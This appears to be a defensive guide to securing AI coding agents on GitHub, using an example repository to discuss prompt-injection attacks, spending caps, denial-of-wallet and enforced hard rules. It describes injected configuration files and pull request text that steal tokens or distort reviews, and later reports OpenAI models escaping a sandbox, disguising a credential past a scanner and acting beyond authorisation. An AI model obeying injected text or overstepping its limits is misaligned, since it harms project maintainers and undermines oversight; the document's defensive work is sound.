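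Isbarov and colleagues attribute the difference to how the software presents the text. Providers have made their models more resistant to instructions in the material under review. But once the software has loaded a file as the operator's instructions, the model can't distinguish an outsider's text from the operator's. Providers can't just stop loading such files, because projects need a way to give the agent their genuine conventions.

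Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks, so an attack's success also depends on the model. The experiment doesn't show whether they resisted because of greater capability, different training or the instructions that surrounded the file. Relying on the next model upgrade for protection would be unwise, because both attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model tested.

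The researchers also tried two of the Claude attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Requests placed in the configuration file succeeded in all five runs of each attack on both platforms. The same requests in a pull request's text always failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, the text version stole a token in all five runs and distorted a review in one of five. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent didn't separate the operator's instructions from the pull request's text, but they didn't confirm this. They wrote both workflows themselves, so the results are weak evidence about GitLab's own agents.

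The attacks on Claude and Codex on GitHub used workflows with the ordinary `pull_request` trigger. With that trigger, a run from a fork of a public repository gets no model key and no permission to post a comment. A stranger would therefore find it hard to repeat these attacks on an unmodified workflow, but somebody who can push a branch to the repository could. For Gemini, the researchers switched to `pull_request_target` to make the secrets available. The new version of `actions/checkout` would probably refuse to fetch the fork's files with that trigger, unless the workflow's author overrode it.

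### What each countermeasure stops

Isbarov and colleagues then tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agents five harmless review tasks to see how much useful work each defence prevented.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | Everything |
| `persist-credentials: false` | 5 | 6 | Four distorted reviews, theft of the Gemini key, denial of wallet |
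| Restricted tools | 4 | 5 | Four distorted reviews, denial of wallet |
| Removing .md files from the checkout | 4 | 3 | Both attacks in the pull request's text, denial of wallet |
| Filter on the author | 4 | 0 | Nothing in this set |
| Advice only, no merging | 4 | 9 | Everything |
| First three defences together | 4 | 2 | A distorted review through the pull request's text, denial of wallet |
| First three plus the author filter | 3 | 0 | Nothing in this set |

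The `persist-credentials` setting, which keeps the job token off the disk, stopped three thefts without blocking any useful work. It didn't protect the Gemini key, which the agent recovered from the memory of the program that had started it. Restricting the agent's tools prevented that theft too, because it required a shell. But one of the harmless tasks also required a shell, so the agent could no longer complete it.

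Neither measure prevented the distorted reviews, because an agent needs no credential or special tool to leave out a flaw. Removing every .md file stopped the distortion caused by a configuration file, but it also removes ordinary documentation, and agents may load instructions from other kinds of file. For example, Gemini's software accepts custom commands in a format called TOML, though the researchers didn't test this route. A workflow would have to exclude every file that the agent's software might load, and that list can grow with each new release.

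A safer design for reviews would keep the default branch checked out on the runner and give the agent the proposed change as text. The agent would then load only instruction files that the maintainers had already accepted. An outsider could still try to influence the agent through the text, but most of the tested models resisted such attempts. The researchers didn't test this design.

An agent that can only give advice can't merge a harmful change, but this restriction didn't stop any of the nine attacks from achieving its original aim. A maintainer who trusts a misleading review may still merge the change by hand.

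The author filter stopped all nine attacks because each came from somebody outside the list of trusted authors. Denial of wallet succeeded against every defence that lacked this filter. The filter refuses to run the agent for anyone not on the list, so an open-source project couldn't use the agent to review outsiders' changes. It also wouldn't help if a harmful configuration file had already reached the main branch.

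For a project that accepts outside contributions, the researchers recommend combining the first three defences. That seems sensible, but the table gives only a rough idea of their value because, with five harmless tasks, a single failure lowers a perfect score to four.

Running each attack only five times also leaves a lot of uncertainty about its success rate. Based on the researchers' 95 per cent confidence intervals, an attack that failed all five times could have a true success rate as high as 43 per cent, and one that succeeded all five times could have a rate as low as 57 per cent. The providers have released newer models since the tests and may have changed their software after the researchers reported the flaws. A team should therefore repeat the tests on its own setup before relying on a particular model's resistance.

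### Approving each run

A project can also require a person's approval before the agent starts. According to GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*, runs triggered by a pull request from a fork may need approval from a maintainer with write access, and GitHub deletes runs that wait more than 30 days for it. For other triggers, Agentic Workflows has a `manual-approval` setting that uses the approval rules of a GitHub environment.

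Isbarov and colleagues left approval out of their table because it changes the service from an automatic review to one that depends on a person. Without the maintainer's approval, the agent never runs, so it can't leak a credential, distort a review or spend money. But approval doesn't change the agent's permissions or the text and files it reads, so the attack can still proceed once the maintainer approves the run.

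Approval therefore helps only if the maintainer first reads the description, including any hidden comments, and every file that the agent would load as instructions. Somebody checking for malicious code could easily overlook a paragraph in CLAUDE.md that resembles an ordinary project convention. People who approve many runs may also stop looking closely. GitHub now holds some suspicious runs automatically, and TechRepublic advises maintainers to refer unclear cases to somebody else rather than approve them to clear the queue.

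Requiring approval makes most sense when checking the input takes much less time than the agent's task. A maintainer might spend two minutes checking a large pull request for planted instructions and save an hour of review. Requiring approval for acme's triage runs would be pointless, because a maintainer who has read the issue can attach the label without the agent. Requiring it for the repair runs, which are meant to happen at night, would delay them until morning.

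### The triggers for acme/shop

The triage agent starts when somebody opens an issue. acme has to specify the `opened` activity because GitHub would otherwise start the workflow for every kind of issue activity, and a stranger could trigger repeated runs by editing a single issue. acme also has to set `roles: all` to let strangers' issues through the preliminary check. This is acceptable because acme has already restricted what the agent can reach and change.

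acme is better off running the agent once per issue, with a separate limit on spending, than running it once an hour to label all the new issues together. An hourly schedule would limit the agent to 24 runs a day however many issues arrived, but the agent would read several strangers' text at once, and one issue could affect the labels on the others, as in Google's example.

The runner holds only acme's default branch, and an issue can't add files to it, so a stranger can't use an issue for configuration-file injection. A file that acme has already merged could still influence both agents. GitHub recommends treating rule files as code, so acme should review changes to CLAUDE.md as carefully as changes to its payment page.

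The repair agent's trigger includes the branch filter that keeps it from reacting to its own failed repairs:

```
on:
  workflow_run:
    workflows: ["Nightly build"]
    types: [completed]
    branches: [main]
```

Agentic Workflows treats this trigger as safe and doesn't check the caller, but it does check that the earlier run belonged to the same repository and didn't come from a fork. In strict mode, it also won't compile a workflow that has no list of branches.

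Isbarov and colleagues attacked a similar repair agent that ran on Claude. Their pull request added a failing test whose error message contained instructions, which the agent would read in the build log. When the pull request came from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release tag to an unreviewed version of the code in all five runs. When it came from a fork, the repair workflow never started and the model never saw the instructions, because the workflow's condition depended on information that GitHub doesn't supply for forks.

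At acme, a stranger's test can't appear in the nightly log until a maintainer has merged it, but an error message from a third-party package could still appear there. If that message misled the agent, the limits on the agent's token and outputs would still prevent the agent from moving a release tag.

A maintainer who wants to start a repair by hand can run the nightly build again, which starts the agent if the build still fails. Adding a manual trigger to the repair workflow wouldn't be enough, because acme's federation rule accepts only runs that another workflow has started, so Anthropic would refuse to issue a credential.

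acme has no use for `pull_request_target`, so it should block that trigger with an event rule for the whole repository. This would also protect acme from a colleague who later copies in a workflow that uses it. An actor rule that admits only staff would be a mistake, because it would stop strangers' issues from reaching the triage agent.

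## Setting spending limits for a run, a day and an organisation

Anyone with a GitHub account can start acme's triage agent by opening an issue, and acme pays for the model each time. Several limits can cap this spending, but they count different things, and some allow more spending than an administrator might expect.

### What one run costs

Model providers charge by the token, with different prices for different kinds. Input tokens are the text that goes to the model, output tokens are the text it returns, and reasoning tokens are the intermediate text that some models produce before they answer. Many providers also store, or cache, the beginning of a conversation so that they can process it again more cheaply. They then charge one price for writing tokens to the cache and a much lower one for reading them back. GitHub's *AI Credits Specification* (2026) calculates the cost of a model call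 as follows:

```
cost in dollars =  input tokens       × input price
                 + output tokens      × output price
                 + cache-read tokens  × cache-read price
                 + cache-write tokens × cache-write price
                 + reasoning tokens   × reasoning price

AI credits      =  cost in dollars ÷ 0.01
```

One AI credit is worth one US cent. A run costs the total price of its calls plus its runner minutes, which GitHub bills separately at their own rate and doesn't convert into credits.

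Suppose acme's repair agent sends 200,000 tokens of fresh input and 1,000,000 cached tokens, and gets 30,000 output tokens back. Prices depend on the model and change often, so acme should use its provider's current list. This example uses the illustrative prices in GitHub's specification:

| Tokens | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 200,000 | $3.00 | $0.60 |
| Cache reads | 1,000,000 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
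| Output | 30,000 | $15.00 | $0.45 |
| Total | | | $1.35, or 135 credits |

If the provider charged the fresh input as cache writes, at $3.75 per million tokens, the total would be 150 credits. Without caching, it would be 405. GitHub lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the providers whose reported input already includes cached tokens, so a script that doesn't subtract them would count them twice and give a total of 435.

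Agents use so many cached tokens because they resend the whole conversation on every turn (one model response and its tool calls). The example fits a run of eleven turns, each adding about 18,000 new tokens. If the agent needed 22 turns, its fresh input and output would double, but its cache reads would rise to about 4.2 million. The run would cost 336 credits, two and a half times as much as the eleven-turn run.

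Runner minutes are free for acme/shop because the repository is public. For private repositories, GitHub's *Cost Management* gives 10 to 30 seconds for the preliminary job and 1 to 15 minutes for the agent's job, plus about a minute and a half to set up each job. GitHub rounds each job up to a whole minute. *Cost Management* also estimates that twenty triage runs a month use about ten minutes, which is inconsistent with those figures. Setting up two jobs per run would take an hour by itself, and the full sequence with safe outputs has more than two jobs.

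Credits are only an estimate of the provider's bill, because Agentic Workflows calculates them from its own price list, which may be out of date or incomplete. If the list has no cache-read price for a model, GitHub substitutes the full input price. The example run would then count as 405 credits even though the provider charged the equivalent of 135, and a cap of 400 would stop it.

### What enforces each limit

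| Limit | What enforces it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per run | The agent software | The agent stops |
| Time per run | GitHub Actions | The agent's step ends, after 20 minutes by default |
| Credits per run | The API proxy, outside the agent's container | The agent can make no more model calls |
| Credits per day | A job that runs before the agent | GitHub opens an issue to report it and skips the agent |
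| Runs per user | The preliminary job | GitHub cancels the new run |
| Concurrency | GitHub Actions | The new run waits, or GitHub cancels a waiting one |
| Limit on the provider's account or workspace | The model provider | Depends on the provider; a hard limit stops everything that uses the account or workspace |
| Copilot budget for an organisation or cost centre | GitHub's billing system | Charges continue unless an administrator has enabled a stop |

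A limit on turns stops an agent that keeps repeating itself, but it limits spending only loosely because a turn has no fixed price. A time limit is also a loose cap on spending, since an agent can spend quickly or slowly, but it is more useful against an agent waiting for a test that will never finish. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* notes that the 20-minute default covers only the agent's step. Custom jobs and the jobs that write changes can run for six hours unless the workflow's author sets a shorter time.

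A credit cap limits cost directly, but its reliability depends on which program counts the credits. Copilot's command-line agent can count the credits it uses and stop at a session limit. GitHub calls this a soft limit because a response in progress when the session reaches the limit still completes. The cost of a response isn't known until the model has finished writing it. If a session with a 100-credit limit has used 95 credits and the next response costs 25, the session ends at 120. GitHub suggests setting the limit above 30 credits because most model calls cost more than 20.

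In Agentic Workflows, the API proxy that holds the model credential enforces the cap on credits per run. A proxy can't determine the length of a response in advance either, so it may also let the total go slightly over. But it handles every request from the agent's container, so it can count requests that a session limit would miss. For example, an agent under a stranger's influence could start a second copy of its own software without a session limit, or write a script that calls the model directly.

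The proxy can also limit the number of model calls in a run. The Agentic Workflows documentation on pkg.go.dev lists this setting separately from the limit on turns. A project that doesn't trust the agent software to count its own turns can limit model calls instead.

### The default caps, and the runs that skip one of them

GitHub's specification sets a default limit of 1,000 credits ($10) for each run and 5,000 credits ($50) for each workflow in any 24-hour period. A workflow's author can change either limit, or turn it off by setting it to -1.

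A copy of GitHub's *Cost Management* from 5 June 2026 says that the daily cap is off unless the author sets it, and that it counts only runs started by the same user. In the specification, published four days later, the cap is on by default and counts all of a workflow's runs together.

A case from the following week confirms that the cap is now on by default. Java.Interop's *Disable daily AIC guardrail for PR reviewer workflow* (2026) records that the default cap blocked the agent that reviewed pull requests for Java.Interop, an open-source library connecting .NET programs to Java. The agent had used 5,502 credits against a cap of 5,000, and the maintainers turned the cap off. They called it a "per-user" cap, which conflicts with the specification. They may have been repeating the older description, and the specification is the better guide to what GitHub intends, though it is still a draft.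 The difference matters to a public project because under a per-user count a stranger could get a fresh allowance by opening another account. acme can check which count applies by setting a very low cap for an hour and opening issues from two accounts.

GitHub exempts runs that a person starts by hand or with a command from the daily cap, because a limit on automatic activity shouldn't block something a person deliberately asked for. A command here means a comment such as `/review`, or a label that the workflow treats as one. GitHub also exempts runs that are called by another workflow or started through the `repository_dispatch` event, because it expects whatever started the run to keep to its own budget. But if an ordinary workflow with no AI budget calls an agent, no daily cap applies to either.

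The rules for recognising these runs also cover runs that there is less reason to exempt. GitHub treats a `workflow_dispatch` run as manual if it arrives without certain routing information, so runs that a script starts every five minutes could qualify. If a workflow includes a command trigger, the specification also exempts runs started by new issues and pull requests, even if these don't contain the command. acme's two triggers, a new issue and the end of the nightly build, are not exempt. If acme later wants a `/triage` command, it should put the command in a separate workflow so that runs started by ordinary issues remain subject to the cap.

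An organisation or enterprise can set its own defaults. According to GitHub's *Governance*, the most specific setting takes precedence, so a figure in the workflow file overrides the repository's, which overrides the organisation's, which overrides the enterprise's. Because a default is not a maximum, an administrator who sets 500 credits per run for the whole organisation can stop a colleague from writing 50,000 in a workflow file only by reviewing the file.

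GitHub's example of such defaults mistakenly sets caps of 5 million credits ("5M") per run, worth $50,000, and 15 million ("15M") per day. The older documentation gives the same two figures in effective tokens, the unit GitHub used before credits. GitHub's *Effective Tokens replaced by AI Credits* (2026) gives the conversion as 10,000 effective tokens to one credit, so the intended caps were probably 500 and 1,500 credits. Anyone who copies the example gets caps too high to stop anything. Older workflows carry a similar risk, because current versions of the software no longer convert the old fields automatically and GitHub tells users to change them by hand.

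### How far spending can pass a daily cap

According to GitHub's release notes for version 0.79.7 of Agentic Workflows, the daily cap now fails "as a hard stop". The stop applies only before an agent starts, when a check adds up the credits used in the past 24 hours. The specification includes no mechanism for interrupting an agent that has already passed this check.

Suppose the triage workflow has used 4,999 credits and ten customers then open issues within the same few seconds. All ten runs pass the check because the total is still below 5,000, and each may then spend up to 1,000 credits. The total can reach 14,999, about three times the cap. In general, a workflow can spend at most just under its daily cap, plus the per-run cap for each run that passes the check at the same time. One ordinary run that started just below the cap would produce the 5,502 credits at Java.Interop.

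Limiting how many runs proceed at once reduces the overshoot, but only if the limit covers the daily check as well as the agent. GitHub's *Concurrency Control* describes two defaults. The first gives each issue its own concurrency group (a set of runs or jobs of which only one may proceed at a time), so runs for different issues can start together. The second is a group that lets only one agent at a time use a given engine, such as Claude. Because the daily check runs in an earlier job, all ten runs can pass it before their agents start running one at a time.

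GitHub's *Control the concurrency of workflows and jobs* explains that normally only one job can wait in a concurrency group, and a newer job cancels and replaces it. GitHub (2026) introduced longer queues in May, so a workflow author can now set `queue: max` to let up to 100 jobs wait. The table shows the worst case for ten runs that start together at 4,999 credits.

| Arrangement | Runs that can spend 1,000 credits | Highest total |
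|---|---|---|
| All ten agents run at once | 10 | 14,999 |
| Agents take turns and all of them can wait | 10 | 14,999 |
| Agents take turns and only one can wait | 2 | 6,999 |
| Whole runs take turns | 1 | 5,999 |

The third arrangement saves money only by cancelling eight runs, which leaves eight issues without a label. The fourth is better because each run checks the total after the previous run has finished. acme can get it by putting every run of the triage workflow in the same group:

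```
concurrency:
  group: acme-triage
  queue: max
```

acme should check that both lines appear in the lock file after it compiles the workflow. The disadvantage is delay. If all the jobs in a run take ten minutes together, a full queue takes almost 17 hours to clear, and GitHub cancels any run that arrives while 100 are already waiting.

The two agents also share the engine's default group, because both run on Claude. If another triage job arrives while the repair agent is waiting its turn, GitHub may cancel the repair, so a busy evening of customer complaints could leave the nightly build broken. acme can avoid this by giving each agent its own engine group.

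### Attacks on the bill, and agents that start themselves

Hatagale, who works on AI security at the company SecureLayer7, says an attacker can run up the victim's bill in a denial-of-wallet attack by making each request as expensive as possible and by sending many requests. The attacker can send very long inputs, ask for the longest possible answer, or set the agent a task that keeps branching into further tasks.

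Only the last of these needs tools, which is why the attack still worked when Isbarov and colleagues restricted them. If text in an issue gets the triage agent to write 30,000 tokens of nonsense, acme pays 45 credits at the example prices. Even if the model recognises the trick and refuses, acme still pays for the text it read. Checks on the agent's output also run too late to prevent the spending, because the tokens have already been generated.

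A cap on each run limits how much an attacker can make a single run cost, and a daily cap limits the total cost of triggering many runs. A thousand hostile issues could cost $10,000 with only the default cap on runs, but about $60 with the default daily cap as well, if runs happen one at a time. However, Hatagale notes that some attackers want to use up a budget so that the service shuts down. Anyone who can exhaust acme's daily cap can switch off its triage agent for up to 24 hours, which is a reason to give the repair agent a separate cap.

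A limit on runs per user slows the attack. Agentic Workflows can limit each user to between one and ten runs in a period of up to three hours. By default the limit exempts people with write access, so at acme it would apply mainly to strangers, the people it should cover. An attacker can open more accounts, but that takes effort, and GitHub may notice. With a limit of five, a genuine customer who reported six bugs in an hour would find the sixth unlabelled.

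A bill of this kind can arise without an attacker. FINOS's *Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls*, a threat description from a foundation for open-source software in finance, also includes poorly controlled loops under "denial of wallet". An agent in a build pipeline can cause a loop by triggering itself, for instance when it opens an issue that its own workflow responds to. The job token prevents the most common loops, but a team may create one by switching to another credential to get its tests running. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* also mentions this risk.

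Loops grow fastest when one run can start several others. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. Five rounds would produce 363 runs and cost about $490 at the price of the example repair run. Safe outputs therefore let a run start only one other workflow by default, after a delay of five seconds. This keeps the number of runs from multiplying, but a repair agent that restarted itself every fifteen minutes would still spend about $130 a day if nothing else stopped it. The daily cap would usually stop it, but restarts through `repository_dispatch` are exempt.

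acme's branch filter already keeps the repair agent from reacting to its own failed corrections. It could still repeat itself slowly. If a correction is waiting for review and the build fails again the next night, the agent will start afresh on the same fault and open a second pull request. Agentic Workflows has a setting called `skip-if-match`, which runs a search in the preliminary job and cancels the run if it finds something. acme can use it to look for an open pull request from the repair agent. This costs a few seconds of a runner's time and no model use at all.

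### Budgets for a whole organisation

Budgets on GitHub don't cover acme's two agents because both use Claude and, as GitHub's *Billing* explains, those charges go directly to the Anthropic account. Only a limit set at Anthropic covers everything acme spends on Claude, including requests made with a stolen access token that never pass through GitHub's proxy. Before relying on that limit, acme should find out whether Anthropic refuses requests once it is reached or only sends a warning, and how quickly Anthropic counts new usage. If Anthropic allows a separate limit for each workspace, acme should put the two agents in separate workspaces so that a flood of issues can't use up the money for repairs.

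For teams that use Copilot, GitHub has budgets for users, cost centres, organisations and enterprises. A cost centre is a group of users or organisations whose costs an enterprise tracks together. GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing* explains that a user's budget is the strictest of these, because it counts from the first credit and always blocks the user at the limit.

That budget doesn't apply when an agent uses the job token, because the organisation pays rather than a user. Instead, GitHub recommends cost centres with their own budgets and caps on each run.

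These replacements leave two gaps. The first is that budgets for cost centres, organisations and enterprises count only spending after the enterprise's shared pool of Copilot credits is empty. Each Business licence adds 1,900 credits a month to this pool, and each Enterprise licence adds 3,900. A company with 20 Business licences has a pool of 38,000 credits. If its agents draw on this pool as its developers do, a single workflow that reached the default daily cap every day would empty it in less than eight days. GitHub has a separate control that limits a cost centre to the credits from its own licences, but an administrator has to enable it.

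The second gap is that charges continue past these budgets unless an administrator selects "Stop usage when budget limit is reached". GitHub gives conflicting advice about this setting. On its reference page, GitHub advises administrators always to enable it. Chiu (2026), in *Managing AI credits*, GitHub's guide for large customers, recommends leaving it off for enterprises and cost centres so that one exhausted budget doesn't halt everyone's work. In Chiu's scheme, administrators get alerts when spending reaches 75, 90 and 100 per cent of a budget, and only individual users' budgets block usage.

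Chiu's advice is meant for cases where people, rather than automated workloads, drive usage and every person has a budget. It doesn't suit an agent that the organisation pays for, because the agent has no user budget to stop it and an overnight alert may go unread until morning. A budget that covers agents should therefore have the stop enabled. But if the cost centre also contains the company's developers, the stop will block them too. An enterprise with many agents can avoid this by keeping the agents' repositories in a separate organisation with its own cost centre.

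An enterprise budget does not cap the whole bill, because it excludes licence fees. In GitHub's example, a company with 400 Business licences at $19 each a month and an enterprise budget of $5,000 could pay up to $12,600.

### The limits for acme/shop

GitHub recommends checking the credits used by a workflow's recent runs and treating the highest as a conservative cap. Its example command retrieves the last five runs. Suppose acme's last five repair runs used 85, 110, 135, 160 and 240 credits, and its triage runs used between 6 and 12.

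A cap of 240 would be too low for the repair agent. If the next run is no different in kind from the last five, it has a one-in-six chance of being the most expensive of the six, and a cap at the previous maximum would then stop it. A cap at the highest cost of twenty runs would be safer, since the next run would exceed it about one time in 21.

Stopping a useful run wastes money because the agent normally requests its pull request at the end. A repair that needs 300 credits and stops at 240 costs acme $2.40 and leaves no correction to review. If acme raises the cap and starts again, the new agent has to reread the log and find the fault again, bringing the total to $5.40. Agentic Workflows issues warnings as a run approaches its cap, which may prompt the agent to finish early. A daily cap wastes much less because it blocks the run before the agent has spent anything.

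acme should therefore set the cap on a single repair well above what a normal one needs, and rely on the daily cap to control the total. Suppose the nightly build fails ten times a month. Raising the cap from 240 to 400 credits affects one or two of those runs, and adds $3.20 to the month's bill if two of them use the full amount. One successful repair would probably save a developer more than that. At some point, though, a higher cap only pays for failure. When a run does reach 400, somebody should read its log. If the agent was trying the same correction for the sixth time, the cap did its job, and if it was running the last tests, the cap is still too low.

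| Limit | Triage agent | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Credits per run | 40 | 400 |
| Credits in 24 hours | 600 | 800 |
| Turns | 6 | 30 |
| Time for the agent's step | 5 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Runs per user | 5 an hour | No limit |
| Concurrency | One whole run at a time, up to 100 waiting | One whole run at a time |

The triage cap allows about 75 ordinary issues a day, or 15 hostile ones that each use the full 40 credits. An attacker could therefore put the agent out of action for a day by filing only 15 issues. acme can accept that because maintainers can attach labels by hand. The repair agent's daily cap allows the nightly run and a second attempt if a maintainer reruns the build. The repair agent needs no limit on runs per user because strangers can't start it.

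With the growth in the earlier example, the repair agent would reach 400 credits after about 25 turns, so its limit of 30 turns matters only if its turns use unusually few credits. Its time limit is 45 minutes because the tests take time, and GitHub's default of 20 minutes might end a repair that was going well.

Because only one run happens at a time, the triage workflow can spend at most 639 credits in 24 hours and the repair workflow 1,199, not counting any response in progress when the cap is reached. Together, these limits come to a little over $18. Under GitHub's defaults, a single workflow could spend $150 if ten runs started at once. acme also has to allow for the second AI agent, which checks the first agent's output and for which GitHub lists a separate default cap.

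A cheaper model would lower the triage bill further, and GitHub recommends lighter models for labelling. But the three models that obeyed instructions in the text of a pull request or issue in Isbarov and colleagues' tests were all from providers' smaller, cheaper ranges, so acme might get more wrong labels. That is probably acceptable for an agent that can only attach labels. GitHub also says one scheduled run for many issues costs less than a run for each, because the agent's instructions go to the model only once. acme accepts the higher cost of separate runs to keep one stranger's text away from another's issue.

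These figures depend on the model and its prices. If acme moved the repair agent to a model that costs twice as much per token, a normal repair would use 270 credits instead of 135, and the most expensive of the five earlier runs would exceed the cap. After any such change, acme should measure a few runs again before leaving the agent to work overnight.

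## Enforcing the rules the agent must not be able to break

acme could also write its limits into the agent's instructions. A line such as "never edit the tests" takes seconds to add, and current models follow such a line most of the time. A hard rule is a limit that the platform enforces whatever the agent decides or reads. The difference matters only in the runs where the agent doesn't comply, and some of those runs involve no attacker.

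### Agents that overstepped without an attacker

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found an improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions are to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox should have blocked this. Earlier models had given up on the pull request, but this one spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then opened a public pull request.

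The contest's instructions were genuine and not meant to mislead an agent. acme's repair agent could face a similar conflict if a package's documentation asked users to report every bug to the package's authors.

In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a scanner, and said so in its comments to the user. OpenAI paused access to the model. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so it trained this one to do better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because steps that each look acceptable can lead to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to log in to other employees' machines without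 a good reason.

In September, OpenAI withheld a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it didn't stay within its authority. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that OpenAI dropped the October release of the model, which sometimes continued tasks without asking the user's permission. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also criticised how it reported its own work to users. The evidence is thinner than for the July case, because it comes from an interview with the Wall Street Journal and the reports give no failure rates. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI faced a choice between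 making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions. acme faces a similar choice, since persistence makes a repair agent useful.

Results also vary with the model and the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in simulations that GPT-6 Astra took certain unsanctioned actions more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a separate review of 122 test runs, UK AISI found that agents acted outside the permitted scope in 10, mostly through one sustained line of activity by a single agent. These figures don't measure failure rates in build pipelines, but they suggest that acme can't assume its next model will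 follow instructions as well as the last one did.

OpenAI's sandbox was also a platform limit, and it failed. A rule that removes an ability is therefore stronger than one that puts a barrier in front of it. If acme's repair agent broke out of its container, its job token would only let it read a public repository. But it could also request OIDC tokens, which is why the rules at other services matter.

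acme can turn "never edit the tests" into a hard rule. GitHub lets the author of an agentic workflow add custom steps to the job that examines the agent's output, and those steps can read the proposed patch. A short script can fail whenever the patch touches the test folder. The agent will then be unable to repair a test that really is wrong, and a developer will have to do it. The written instruction is still worth keeping, because without it the agent might spend four dollars on a correction that the script rejects.

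### Eight hard rules

Each rule in the table has a test in which somebody at acme tries to break it.

| Rule | Setting that enforces it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never uses a person's account | The workflow uses the job token, and acme stores no personal access token | List the stored secrets, then check that a test label appears under github-actions[bot] |
| It holds no long-lived key | Federation with Anthropic | Delete the old API key and run both agents, which should still reach the model |
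| It can't change its own workflow, instructions or budget | The job token can't edit workflow files, and the main branch requires approval from the owners of sensitive files | Propose a change to CLAUDE.md and try to merge it with the approval of somebody who doesn't own the file |
| It can't write to the main branch | Branch protection requires a pull request | Have a script with `contents: write` push a harmless commit to main |
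| It can't approve or merge its own work | The workflow permits no output that approves or merges, and main requires an owner's approval | Have a script approve a test pull request with the job token, then try to merge it |
| It can't reach release credentials | A protected environment holds them | Start a test job that names the environment, and check that it gets no secrets without approval |
| It stops when a check fails | The writing job needs a "safe" verdict from the checking job | Add a checking step that always fails, and check that no label appears |
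| It stops at a limit | The API proxy and the time limit | Set the cap to one credit for one run, and check that the agent stops early |

Several of these tests use a script because an agent may decline to attempt the forbidden action. If the repair agent refuses to push to main, acme learns something about the model but not whether the branch rule works. A script with the same permissions will attempt the push every time. acme can keep the script in a workflow on a test branch.

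The third rule needs two settings because the job token's restriction covers workflow files but not everything that influences the agent. An agent could still change CLAUDE.md, or a script that the nightly build runs, and only the review could block that change.

For the seventh rule, a missing verdict has to count as a failure. GitHub requires the checking job to complete successfully before any writing job starts, so a crash in the checker blocks the change just as a detected threat would. Likewise, when one request depends on an earlier one, GitHub doesn't count a skipped or cancelled prerequisite as a success.

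### Review and deployment gates

A protected branch is one that people and programs can change only under conditions the repository's administrators have set. For main, acme requires a pull request, passing tests and one approval. Some other settings become more important once an agent writes part of the code.

GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an option to require approval from code owners, the people or teams responsible for particular files. acme lists them in a file called CODEOWNERS, where later lines take precedence over earlier ones:

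```
*             @acme/maintainers
/.github/     @acme/platform
/scripts/     @acme/platform
CLAUDE.md     @acme/platform
AGENTS.md     @acme/platform
/payment/     @acme/payments
```

The first line guards against approvals by the job token, which can approve pull requests because acme lets it open them. The token acts as github-actions[bot], which belongs to none of these teams, so its approval can't satisfy the rule for any file. The second line covers the agents' workflows, including their tools, triggers and spending caps. It also covers CODEOWNERS itself if acme keeps the file in that folder.

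A second option dismisses an approval when somebody adds new commits. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), warns that without this option a developer can get one version approved and merge another, or an attacker can slip in code just before the merge. An agent that pushes corrections in response to review comments could do the same without bad intent.

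A third option requires someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it. Otherwise, a maintainer could add a commit to a pull request opened by the repair agent and then approve the pull request, including their own unreviewed code, because the bot is the author. The option requires a second maintainer to approve in that case. acme should also restrict who may dismiss a review, so that a colleague in a hurry can't remove an objection.

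Administrators can bypass branch protection unless acme applies it to them too, and the protection itself has had flaws. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) explains that GitHub used to combine approvals from different pull requests, so code could enter a protected branch without an approved pull request.

Approval to merge is separate from approval to release. acme keeps its publishing credentials in an environment called release and requires a named reviewer to approve each job that uses it. GitHub withholds the environment's secrets from the job until the reviewer approves it. acme also limits the environment to the main branch and prevents people from approving deployments they started. Any workflow can name the environment, but if an agent managed to add one, its job would still need the reviewer's approval.

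If acme publishes through federation instead of a stored key, the receiving service should accept only OIDC tokens whose subject includes the environment's name. The repair agent's tokens don't include it, so the service would reject them. The gate also has to cover every credential that can publish to users, including any used for nightly versions. Cline's approval rule didn't cover its nightly credentials.

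### What Copilot cloud agent may not do

GitHub has built many of these rules into Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub, the agent can push to only one branch, normally a new one whose name begins with `copilot/`. If somebody mentions the agent in a pull request, it pushes to that pull request's branch instead. The agent can't run `git push` or other Git commands directly, and the repository's branch protections apply to it.

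The agent opens pull requests as drafts. It can't mark a draft as ready for review, approve a pull request or merge one. By default, the project's workflows don't run on the agent's code until someone with write access has reviewed it and clicked a button, though an administrator can turn this requirement off.

GitHub also bars the person who asked Copilot for a change from approving it. Otherwise, someone could have the bot write a change and then approve it themselves. When Copilot runs as an automation, on a schedule or after an event, GitHub attributes the work to whoever created the automation, and that person can't approve it either. This restriction achieves little in a repository that doesn't require approvals.

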